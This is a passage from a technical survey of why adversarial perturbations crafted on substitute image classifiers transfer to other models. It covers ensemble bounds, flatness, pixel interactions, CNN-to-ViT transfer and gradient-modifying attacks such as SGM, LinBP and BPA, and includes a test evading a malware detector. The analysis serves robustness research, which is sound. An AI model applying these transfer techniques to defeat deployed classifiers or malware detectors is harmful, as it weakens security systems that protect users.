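| What the procedure adjusts | The parameters | The perturbation |
| What it fits them to | Training images | Substitute models |
| What it aims for | Low loss | High loss |
| What tests the result | New images | Target models |

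If the analogy holds, an attacker with more substitutes should be able to optimise harder without overfitting. The same paper has evidence for this from examples crafted on three networks at once and tested on a fourth. I-FGSM now beat FGSM on all four held-out networks, by 72.1 to 45.7 per cent on Inception-v3 and by 43.5 to 35.9 per cent on ResNet-152.

The usual attack, however, uses only one substitute, which is like training on a single example. The attacker adjusts 150,528 colour values to suit one model and cannot tell which of that model's peaks other models share. Sampling theory does not guarantee that such a perturbation will transfer, and when it does, it is because trained models resemble one another.

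Learning theory also usually assumes that the training and test data are independent draws from the same source. Substitutes are rarely independent, because many of them were trained on the same images. The target may also come from a different model family, such as when the substitutes are ResNets and the target is a ViT.

### Transferability error

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give the analogy a formal version. They imagine a population of models with parameters θ, from which the attacker has drawn *N* substitutes. For an altered image *x′* with correct label *y*, they distinguish the average loss over the population from the average over the substitutes:

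$$L_P(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\ell(f(\theta;x'),y)\right], \qquad L_E(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(\theta_i;x'),y)$$

The attacker wants the image *x*\* that maximises *L*_P within the budget, but can only compute *L*_E, and so ends up with a different image, *x*^adv. The transferability error is the loss that the attacker misses out on:

$$TE = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x^{adv})$$

It is zero for the most transferable perturbation possible and positive for any worse one. To bound it, one can split it into three parts:

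$$TE = \left[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\right] + \left[L_E(x^*) - L_E(x^{adv})\right] + \left[L_E(x^{adv}) - L_P(x^{adv})\right]$$

The middle part can't be positive, because *x*^adv maximises the loss on the substitutes. Each of the other two parts is at most the largest gap between *L*_P and *L*_E, so the error is at most twice that gap. This bound has the same form as a standard result on how well a trained model does on new data.

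For a squared loss, Yao and colleagues also show that

$$TE = L_P(x^*) - \left(\bar f(x^{adv}) - y\right)^2 - \operatorname{Var}_\theta f(\theta;x^{adv})$$

where *f̄* is the population's average output. They call the squared term vulnerability and the variance diversity. The first is large when the average model is badly wrong, and the second when the models disagree about the altered image. A rise in either lowers the error.

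The formula measures average loss, not the number of models fooled. Suppose the correct label is +1 and a negative output means a wrong answer. One perturbation makes half the models output −1 and half output +1, so the average squared loss is 2, made up of a vulnerability of 1 and a diversity of 1. A second perturbation makes every model output −0.4, so the average loss is 1.96. The second fools every model and the first only half, but the first has the lower transferability error because its average loss is higher.

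The main theorem bounds the error in terms of the substitutes. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$TE \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_a^{1/a}}{\delta}}$$

Here β is the largest possible loss, *a* is any constant above 1, and γ = *a*/(*a* − 1). The first term, *R*_N, measures complexity. It is high if, for almost any division of the substitutes into two groups, some input gives a high loss on one group and a low loss on the other. For simple feed-forward networks, its upper limit shrinks as 1/√*N* and grows with the size of the weights. *H*_a measures how much the substitutes' parameters depend on one another, and equals 1 if they are independent. The bound is therefore lower with many substitutes that are simple and independent.

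The bound is of little use for estimating actual success rates. The error can never exceed β, but at 95 per cent confidence the bound's second term alone exceeds β with fewer than 92 substitutes, even if they are fully independent. The largest ensemble in the paper's main experiments had 18. Those experiments do support the direction of the advice, since adding small networks to the ensemble raised the success rate against a separately trained ResNet-18 on three image datasets.

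### Sharp and flat maxima

The theory doesn't explain what the attacker overfits to. One candidate is a sharp maximum, a point where the loss is high but drops quickly nearby. At a flat maximum, neighbouring points also have high loss. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) connects this idea to the observation that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat region of the loss.

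Flatness could help because the loss near a flat peak falls less when the target's peak is displaced from the substitute's. Suppose the substitute has a sharp peak with a loss of 10 − 4*s*² at distance *s* from the top and a flat one with a loss of 8 − 0.5*s*², and the target has the same two peaks, each displaced by *s*. If the displacement is 1, the top of the substitute's sharp peak has a loss of 10 on the substitute but only 6 on the target, while the top of the flat peak has 8 on the substitute and 7.5 on the target. If the displacement is only 0.5, however, the sharp peak is better on the target too, with a loss of 9 against about 7.9. If the target has no peak nearby, the substitute's flatness is irrelevant.

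The main evidence for the hypothesis is that several attacks that seek flat maxima transfer better than I-FGSM. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) raises the loss at the point near the current example where it is lowest, and PGN penalises steep gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, acknowledges that the link between flatness and transfer still lacked a theoretical analysis.

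Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, call the assumed link between flatness and transferability questionable. They derive a bound on transferability and, according to a summary by Yao and colleagues, conclude that flatness alone doesn't determine whether an example transfers. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also derives a bound, which includes both flatness and the discrepancy between the models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that a flat region is of little use to an attacker if the loss there is low.

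Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, accept the hypothesis but argue that existing attacks can mistake a sharp region for a flat one. They define two measures of flatness within a radius ξ of the adversarial example:

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x'}\left(L(x^{adv}) - L(x')\right), \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \cdot \max_{x'}\left\|\nabla L(x')\right\|_2$$

Two measures describe how flat the loss is around an adversarial example, with lower values meaning a flatter region. The first, which RAP tries to reduce, is the largest drop in loss within a given radius. The second, which PGN tries to reduce, is the steepest slope within that radius, multiplied by the radius. According to the paper that proposes the AFA attack, RAP can get stuck if its search radius is too small, while PGN can settle on a small plateau surrounded by steep drops. The paper calls this second problem deceptive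 flatness, and its attack combines both measures.

The problem seems to be how attacks estimate flatness, more than the second definition itself. The loss can't drop by more than the steepest slope times the distance travelled, so a low Ψ₁ within a ball of radius ξ guarantees a low Ψ₀ there. A plateau with a steep edge inside the ball would have a high Ψ₁. An attack can miss that edge only because it samples a limited number of points or uses too small a radius.

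AFA transferred better than the other attacks. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, it fooled Inception-v4 on 95.2 per cent of the images, compared with 90.5 for PGN and 80.6 for RAP. On a ViT, the figures were 56.7, 50.7 and 23.7 per cent. The direct evidence that AFA's examples lie on flatter peaks is weaker. It consists of plots of the loss along two random directions for a few images. Since each image has 268,203 colour values, two random directions are unlikely to include the steepest ones.

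AFA's update rule also makes it hard to credit the attack's success to the flatness terms. The rule performed much worse before the researchers added the plain gradients at three nearby points. At the published settings, each plain gradient has a weight of about 1, while the two differences that represent flatness have a weight of about 0.0016 each. The attack chooses the nearby points for their lower loss, so raising the loss there may itself flatten the peak. But the attack also averages gradients from many places, which could improve transfer for other reasons.

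Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer a bound too. Rewritten in terms of ordinary loss, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[L_{\text{target}}(x')\right] \ge L_{\text{substitute}}(x^{adv}) - \Psi - D$$

where the average is over points near the adversarial example, Ψ combines the two measures of flatness, and *D* is the largest discrepancy between the two models' losses in that area. A flatter peak improves the guarantee, but a large *D* can make it worthless. The attacker can reduce Ψ on the substitute and can't measure *D* without the target.

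### Interactions between pixels

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) look for overfitting in the perturbation itself. They treat each changed pixel as a player in a cooperative game, where the team's score is the model's highest output for a wrong class minus its output for the correct one. A pixel's Shapley value is its share of the score, the average of what it adds to every possible group of other changed pixels. The interaction between two pixels is what they contribute as a pair, minus what each contributes when the other is left unchanged.

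Suppose a perturbation changes two pixels. Each change alone raises the substitute's score by 1, and both together raise it by 5. The interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, so most of the attack's effect depends on the combination. The attack could lose that part of its effect on a target that combines the same pixels differently.

The researchers prove that, on average, a multi-step attack produces larger interactions than a single step of the same total size. A follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), traces the difference to the curvature of the loss. A single step uses only the gradient at the original image, while an iterative attack recomputes the gradient as it moves, which strengthens the perturbation's components along directions where the loss curves upwards.

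The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. Let β now be the total step size and λ the curvature in some direction. Compared with a single step, an attack with infinitely many tiny steps multiplies the movement in that direction by

$$\frac{e^{\beta\lambda}-1}{\beta\lambda}$$

The factor is about 3.2 when βλ = 2 and 0.43 when βλ = −2. Curvature also produces the interactions, because in a quadratic loss the effect of changing one pixel depends on the other pixels only through the curvature terms that link them. This explains poor transfer if models share less of their curvature than of their gradients. That condition is plausible, but it does not follow from the calculation.

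Wang, Ren and colleagues tested the link with transfer by crafting perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets, another family of CNNs, and transferring them between the families. They varied the attack's settings but stopped every attack at the same ℓ₂ length. For every pair of models, settings that produced larger interactions gave weaker transfer. Penalising interactions during the attack also improved transfer. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, although the penalty may also change other properties of the perturbation. The proofs use plain gradient steps, so they do not directly cover I-FGSM, which keeps only the gradient's sign.

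### Noisy gradients

The gradient can also mislead an attack that is still far from a peak. Suppose the loss is *u* + 0.1 sin(50*u*), where *u* is the distance moved in some direction. The sine term is a ripple that never changes the loss by more than 0.1, but it makes the slope swing between −4 and 6. The gradient therefore points the wrong way in many places, even though the loss rises steadily over longer distances. If two models share the broad slope but have different ripples, an attack that follows the substitute's gradient exactly will waste part of its budget on the substitute's ripples.

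*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) credits Wu and colleagues (2018) with finding that a locally rough loss surface harms transfer. To counter this, Wu and colleagues averaged the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that this averaging also tends to reduce interactions between pixels, so the two explanations overlap.

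Gradients that change sign between steps also make I-FGSM's perturbations smaller. If the gradient for a colour value had a random sign at each of the ten steps of 1.6/255, the value would typically move 1.6/255 × √10, or about 5/255, compared with 16/255 under FGSM. FGSM's perturbation therefore has a larger ℓ₂ norm, which might explain some of its advantage.

### What happens with more steps

If iteration causes harmful overfitting, transfer should decline as the number of steps grows. Dong and colleagues found this decline when they attacked Inception-v3 with one to ten steps of I-FGSM and tested the resulting examples on three other networks. But their algorithm divides the perturbation budget by the number of steps, so each step gets smaller as the number grows, and it becomes harder for each pixel to reach the limit. They noted that the larger perturbations produced by their momentum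 method might help explain its better transfer.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, kept the step size fixed and ran I-FGSM for more steps. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and a budget of 16/255, transfer rose with the number of steps and then levelled off. Given enough steps, I-FGSM overtook FGSM. They concluded that I-FGSM's poor reputation came from running it for too few steps. Transfer closely followed the ℓ₂ length of the perturbation, but length can't be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM overtook FGSM even though FGSM already has nearly the greatest length the budget allows.

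The same pattern held for a finer measure of success, the position of the correct label in the model's ranking of all 1,000 classes. An attack that pushed the correct label further down the substitute's ranking also pushed it further down the target's. This contradicts the idea that attacks that are stronger on the substitute must be weaker on the target.

The benchmark's ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to exactly the budget, so its comparison puts I-FGSM at the same disadvantage as Dong and colleagues' experiment. The table at the start of this section is therefore poor evidence that further optimisation harms transfer. An attack can still overfit in a weaker sense, succeeding almost every time on the substitute and much less often on other models, even if extra steps don't reduce transfer.

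Results with several substitutes are also evidence against a general rule that iteration hurts transfer. Yao and colleagues ran a momentum attack for 20 steps on ensembles of small networks, and success against the ResNet-18 rose steadily. However, momentum and multiple substitutes both stabilise the gradient, so this is weak evidence about plain I-FGSM on one model. Dong and colleagues also compared one-step and iterative attacks under an ℓ₂ budget, using six substitutes at a time. The iterative attack did better on three of the four ordinary held-out networks and worse on all three adversarially trained ones. On one of the adversarially trained networks, the one-step attack succeeded 32.4 per cent of the time and the iterative attack 19.9 per cent.

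### A test on malware

FGSM also had the advantage in a test outside image classification. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest that classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless from 30 numerical features. They trained a small neural network on the forest's answers, crafted examples on it with FGSM and ten-step PGD, and submitted these to the forest. The budget is in standard deviations of each feature:

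| Budget | FGSM | PGD | ℓ₂ length of PGD's perturbation relative to FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 0.842 |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 0.793 |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 0.782 |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.775 |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.770 |

The researchers attribute the difference to overfitting, and report a wider gap between substitute and target for PGD than for FGSM. They measure this gap by dividing each attack's success on the forest by its success on the neural network. At a budget of 0.15, the ratio is 0.80 for FGSM and 0.66 for PGD.

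Dividing the success rates on the forest by these ratios gives a success rate of about 66 per cent on the neural network for both attacks at every budget. But the text describes success on the substitute as rising with the budget. Either the 66 per cent is right and PGD fit the substitute no better than FGSM by this measure, or it is wrong and the ratios don't measure the gap.

PGD's perturbations were also 21.4 per cent shorter on average. The length of FGSM's perturbations is proportional to the budget, so the published figures allow a rough comparison at equal length. At a budget of 0.10, PGD's perturbation is as long as FGSM's would be at about 0.078. Interpolating between FGSM's results gives a success rate of about 40 per cent at that length, which cuts the gap in success rate from 9.2 points to about 3.5. At a budget of 0.20, PGD's perturbation is slightly longer than FGSM's at 0.15,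 but its success rate is 7.7 points lower. So length explains much of the difference at some budgets but not at the largest.

The thresholds in the forest's trees could explain part of the rest. An attack benefits from pushing many features past these thresholds, and FGSM changes nearly every feature by the maximum allowed amount. PGD may leave some features short of a threshold even if it has not overfitted.

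The success rates also include samples that the forest misclassified without any perturbation, about 11.8 per cent of the test set. This exaggerates the effect of both attacks, especially at the smallest budget. The experiment covers one pair of models, and the researchers changed the features directly without checking that a working program could have the new values.

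## Transfer between different architectures

An attack usually loses more of its effect the less the target's design resembles the substitute's. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM examples crafted on ResNet-50 fool the other three CNNs on 29.3 per cent of the images on average, and the four transformers on 12.3 per cent. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum (a running total of past gradients), raises these averages to 49.6 and 22.8 per cent, but the ratio is still about two to one. The table also includes two attacks crafted on a ViT:

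| Target | I-FGSM from ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 | PNAPA from ViT | TGR from ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 47.3% | 57.9% |
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 69.3% | 80.3% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 53.4% | 62.7% | 76.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 53.9% | 61.4% |
| Visformer | 14.4% | 26.2% | 58.7% | 69.2% |
| Swin | 15.7% | 28.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| PiT | 11.7% | 22.5% | 55.8% | 61.3% |
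| ViT | 7.5% | 14.5% | 95.3% | 99.8% |

The much stronger results from the ViT in the last two columns may be due to the attacks rather than the choice of substitute. PNAPA and TGR are specialised attacks that alter how the gradient passes through a transformer, and the benchmark has no plain I-FGSM or MI-FGSM results from a ViT to compare with those from ResNet-50.

Transfer also depends on more than how similar the two designs are. The ViT's examples fool VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 more often than they fool PiT, another transformer, probably because these two CNNs are easier to fool in general. Examples crafted on ResNet-50 fool Visformer, which mixes convolution and attention, no more often than they fool Swin, which has attention in every block.

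### The same attack in both directions

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) ran the same attacks with two substitutes, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a mid-sized ViT with 16 × 16-pixel patches. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that both models classified correctly, set a budget of 16/255, and counted only examples that fooled the substitute. DI, the third attack in the table, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient.

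| Attack | ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 to ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.3% | 10.2% | 49.0% | 57.6% |
| PGD with momentum | 6.2% | 21.6% | 67.1% | 62.7% |
| DI | 7.1% | 36.7% | 85.4% | 87.8% |

Adversarial examples transfer far more often within an architecture family than between families. Between the two families, the ViT's examples transfer 3.5 to 5 times as often as the ResNet's. Against VGG-16, however, ResNet-50 is the better substitute with PGD, fooling it on 40.9 per cent of the images compared with 17.0 per cent for ViT-B/16.

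Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured every pairing of seven ImageNet models at almost the same budget. For each pair they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, and reported the highest of the three rates. Their set includes two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are large ResNet-style CNNs pretrained on a bigger image collection and then fine-tuned. Each row below is a substitute and each column a target:

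| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-50 | BiT-152 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| BiT-152 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 28.0% | – | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% | – |

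The transfer rates between ViTs and ResNets are higher than those Yu and colleagues reported, but the asymmetry is the same. Gradient alignment alone can't explain the asymmetry, because the cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model the attacker starts from. A difference in how easily the models are fooled could explain part of it. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked each model directly with a single FGSM step, they fooled ResNet-50 on 88.2 per cent of the images and ViT-B-16 on 76.9 per cent.

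Fragility doesn't explain the BiT results. The same direct attack fools BiT-50 and ViT-L-16 about equally often (71.3 and 72.1 per cent), yet examples crafted on ViT-L-16 fool BiT-50 on 40.0 per cent of the images, while those crafted on BiT-50 fool ViT-L-16 on only 8.4 per cent. An iterative attack on BiT-50 may exploit more features that only BiT-50 uses, but these experiments don't test that.

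### What differs inside the models

A CNN's filters are local, whereas a ViT relates whole patches to one another. Patch size affects transfer even between two ViTs. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues found that 88.9 per cent of examples from ViT-B-16 transferred to ViT-L-16, which has twice as many layers and the same patch size. Only 57.1 per cent transferred to ViT-B-32, which has the same number of layers as ViT-B-16 but patches twice as wide. From ViT-B-32 to ViT-B-16, the rate was 84.1 per cent.

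The two families also rely on different spatial frequencies. High frequencies are changes between neighbouring pixels, such as fine grain, and low frequencies are gradual changes over larger areas. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ViTs rely less on high-frequency patterns, and suggested this as a reason why ViTs' adversarial examples transfer better to CNNs. A perturbation crafted on a CNN may consist largely of fine grain that hardly affects a ViT, while a ViT's perturbation consists more of coarse patterns that both models use. With FGSM, the ViTs' examples could even be stronger than the CNNs' at large perturbation budgets.

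Yu and colleagues attribute the high transfer between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 partly to the skip connections, or shortcuts around blocks, in both networks. But shared skip connections are not necessary for transfer, since PGD examples from ResNet-50 also fool VGG-16, which has none, on 40.9 per cent of the images. They are not enough for transfer either, since the same examples fool ViT-B/16, which has skip connections in every block, on 2.3 per cent.

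### Separating architecture from seed, data and training

Two models with different architectures usually also differ in their random seed, and often in their training data and training procedure. Mahmood and colleagues isolated the effect of the seed by training a second copy of each CIFAR model. Examples crafted on one ResNet-56 fooled another on 85.9 per cent of the images, so changing the seed alone lowered the rate by about 14 points. The rate was no lower on a ResNet-164, at 87.2 per cent, but fell to 9.0 per cent on ViT-B-16. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the three rates were 70.8, 68.9 and 22.2 per cent.

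Examples crafted on one copy of a ViT or BiT fooled another copy on 89.6 to 100 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. These copies probably started from the same published pretrained weights, which would make them more alike than two networks trained from scratch. The ResNets are therefore a better guide to the effect of the seed.

ResNet-56 and the ViT differ in both architecture and pretraining, so either could contribute to the drop between them. BiT-50 helps to separate the two effects because it is a 50-layer CNN with skip connections, like ResNet-50, but had the same kind of large-scale pretraining as the ViTs. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's examples fooled ResNet-152 on 86.7 per cent of images but BiT-50 on only 55.3 per cent, and BiT-50's examples fooled ResNet-50 on 24.7 per cent. Pretraining can therefore matter more than a threefold difference in depth, although BiT models also normalise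 their internal signals differently from ordinary ResNets. Shared pretraining is not enough for transfer, since BiT-50's examples fooled the ViTs less than 12 per cent of the time.

Image resolution also had a large effect. Examples from a ViT-L-16 that takes 512 × 512 pixel images fooled the 224-pixel version of the same architecture on 43.4 per cent of the images, while examples from the smaller 224-pixel ViT-B-16 fooled it on 89.1 per cent. Resizing an image distorts its perturbation, which may explain some of this gap.

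Transfer also depends on the training objective. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* compared encoders trained in four ways: with labels, by contrasting pairs of images, by filling in hidden parts of an image, and as diffusion models. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between these groups. The paper concludes that the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues described are useful mainly to models trained with the same kind of objective.

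Sharing training images matters less, at least on simple tasks. Demontis and colleagues obtained transfer between models trained on separate halves of a dataset. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) varied the model, the class balance and the image source separately, and found that gradient-based attacks were less effective when the architectures differed. Success also depended on the task. Attacks transferred poorly to models that separated bicycles from motorbikes almost perfectly, and better to models that were less accurate at distinguishing men from women.

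### Same mistakes and different mistakes

The success rate of an untargeted attack doesn't show whether the two models made the same mistake. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, therefore sorted the outcomes into three groups. For example, an attack might alter an image of a cat that both models classify correctly so that the substitute labels it "dog". The target is unfooled if it still labels the image "cat", makes the same mistake if it labels it "dog", and makes a different mistake if it labels it "frog".

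In one experiment, Waseda and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to craft targeted adversarial examples from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on a VGG-16. Of the 4,586 that fooled the ResNet-18, the VGG-16 classified 3,910 correctly, made the same mistake on 426 and made a different mistake on 250. The same mistake accounts for 63 per cent of the VGG-16's errors. If its errors had fallen at random among the nine wrong classes, the share would have been about 11 per cent.

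Across three datasets of small images, when an adversarial example fooled the target model, the target usually chose the same wrong class as the substitute. The rate of these same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate, partly because same mistakes make up most of that rate. Both rates were highest when the two models belonged to the same architecture family and when the target was an earlier training stage of the substitute.

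Even nearly identical models sometimes made different mistakes on the same adversarial example. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a one-step targeted attack produced different mistakes in about 20 per cent of cases when the two models had the same architecture and initial weights, and differed only through randomness in training, such as the order of the images. Larger perturbations led both models to make the same mistake more often, but the rate of different mistakes stayed level or rose.

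Waseda and colleagues propose that one perturbation can contain non-robust features of several classes, to which the models give different weights. To test this, they searched for examples that pushed one model towards a randomly chosen class and a second model towards another:

$$\min_{x'} \; L\left(F_1(x'), y_1\right) + L\left(F_2(x'), y_2\right) \quad \text{within the budget}$$

This worked on more than 90 per cent of the images from CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They then trained new networks on the altered images, once with the first model's wrong labels and once with the second's, and tested them on ordinary images. For two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights, the new networks reached 50 to 54 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the first set of labels and about 59 per cent with the second. Random guessing gives 10 per cent, so the same images contained useful features of both wrong classes.

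The result was less clear for a ResNet-18 paired with a VGG-16. When trained on the labels meant for the VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0 per cent accuracy, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2 per cent, no better than guessing. The two architectures may differ in which features they can learn, or that training run may have failed. The experiment also used examples built to cause different mistakes. It therefore shows that one perturbation can contain features of two classes, but it doesn't show that such features cause every different mistake in an ordinary attack.

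### The skip gradient method

An attacker can also change how the substitute computes its gradient. The backward pass computes the gradient by working from the loss back through the layers to the pixels. The attacks below alter only this pass, leaving the substitute's predictions unchanged, to favour the parts of the gradient that other models are more likely to share.

The skip gradient method (SGM) comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*. A ResNet block computes *z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ₊₁(*z*ᵢ), where *z*ᵢ is the block's input and *f*ᵢ₊₁ is its convolutional part, the residual module. SGM multiplies the gradient by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, whenever it passes back through a residual module. For a network with *n* blocks, the gradient becomes

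$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n}\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary gradient. For two blocks whose modules have derivatives *a* and *b*, the product is 1 + γ*a* + γ*b* + γ²*ab*, with one term for each of the four routes back through the blocks. If γ is 0.5, the route along both skip connections keeps its full weight, each route through one module keeps half, and the route through both modules keeps a quarter. The method adds no computation and works with any gradient-based attack.

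Wu and colleagues got the idea from an experiment in which they blocked some of these routes in a ResNet-18 and tested the resulting I-FGSM examples on a VGG-19. Skipping the last two residual modules raised the success rate from 52.5 to 62.1 per cent. The attacker can't drop the modules altogether, because the skip connections alone carry too little information about the image.

With γ = 0.5 and Inception-v3 as the target, SGM raised PGD's success rate for all eight substitutes the researchers tried. The gain was smallest for ResNet-18, from 23.2 to 28.9 per cent, and largest for DenseNet-169, from 30.9 to 60.5 per cent. The researchers observed that, within each family, networks with more skip connections gave more transferable examples. But these networks are also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connections.

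### Linear backpropagation and BPA

Many CNNs apply the ReLU function after their convolutions. ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so in the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by 1 where its input was positive and by 0 where it was negative. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) introduces linear backpropagation (LinBP), which passes the gradient through the later layers as if their ReLUs weren't there.

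In a residual block with weight matrices *W*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ₊₁ and a ReLU between them, the ordinary derivative is 1 + *W*ᵢ*M*ᵢ*W*ᵢ₊₁, where *M*ᵢ is a diagonal matrix of the ReLU's ones and zeros. Dropping *M*ᵢ would enlarge the residual module's share of the gradient, the opposite of what SGM does. LinBP therefore rescales that share to its original size:

$$1 + \alpha_i W_i W_{i+1}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\|W_i M_i W_{i+1}\|_2}{\|W_i W_{i+1}\|_2}$$

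Guo and colleagues tested an old suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues that examples transfer because networks behave almost linearly. They first removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, this raised I-FGSM's success against a wide ResNet from 64.3 to 76.7 per cent, even though it made the VGG-19 less accurate. Retraining the altered network for the best number of passes raised the success rate to 91.4 per cent. LinBP, which needs no retraining because the predictions still come from the intact network, reached 91.6 per cent. It raised I-FGSM's average success across five targets from 51.5 to 78.4 per cent.

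*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* proves that LinBP also produces smaller interactions between pixels than an ordinary multi-step attack does. The proof covers a simplified version without the sign function or clipping.

In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) found that randomly setting more of a ResNet-50's gradient to zero made attacks transfer less well. Replacing zeros in the ReLU's derivative with ones improved transfer, and replacing all of them improved it most. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small window, so their derivative is 1 for that value and 0 for the others. For these layers, transfer peaked when the researchers replaced about 30 per cent of the zeros.

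Their backward propagation attack (BPA) uses smooth substitutes for both derivatives. For a ReLU with input *z*, it uses the derivative of a similar but smoother function, SiLU:

$$\sigma(z)\left(1 + z\,(1-\sigma(z))\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This equals 0.93 at *z* = 1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.07 at −1, and it approaches the ReLU's own values of 1 and 0 further out. In a max-pooling window *w*, each value *z* receives the share

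$$\frac{e^{tz}}{\sum_{v \in w} e^{tv}}$$

where the setting *t* controls how strongly the largest value dominates. If a window holds 3, 2, 1 and 0 and *t* is 1, the shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, compared with 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the ordinary backward pass.

Wang, Tong and He argue that the zeros make the gradient less relevant to the loss. But the ordinary gradient is exact for the substitute, since a ReLU with a negative input doesn't respond to a tiny change. More plausibly, which ReLUs are inactive is partly specific to one network and one image, and an inactive ReLU may become active over a step as large as the budget. The smoothed gradient would then describe the substitute less accurately and other models better.

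The benchmark ran all three methods on ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM as the underlying attack:

| Target | MI-FGSM | With SGM | With LinBP | With BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 73.2% | 87.7% | 96.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 75.7% | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4% | 45.9% | 47.5% | 84.9% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 41.1% | 44.0% | 75.1% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 41.9% | 37.2% | 65.3% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 33.5% | 22.7% | 50.2% |
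| ViT | 14.5% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 41.4% |

BPA has by far the highest success rate on every target, although it fools ResNet-50 itself slightly less often than plain MI-FGSM does (96.2 against 99.9 per cent). LinBP beats SGM on the CNNs but not on most of the transformers. Yu and colleagues found the same reversal with PGD. LinBP fooled VGG-16 on 91.5 per cent of the images and SGM did so on 85.4 per cent, but against ViT-B/16 LinBP's rate was 9.5 per cent and SGM's was 13.4 per cent. One possible reason is that transformers have skip connections but usually no ReLUs.

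### Changing the gradient in vision transformers

A ViT block has two parts, each with its own skip connection. The first is the attention module *A*, and the second is a small fully connected network *M*, which processes each token (the list of numbers for one patch) separately. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extend SGM to this design by decaying the gradient through both modules:

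$$\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z'}\right)\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}\right)$$

Here *z* is the block's input and *z′* is the signal between the two modules. The part of the gradient that passes through both modules is multiplied by γ², which shrinks it, and the part that follows only skip connections is unchanged. The method applies the same principle to Inception networks, whose blocks have parallel routes of different lengths, by decaying the longer routes more.

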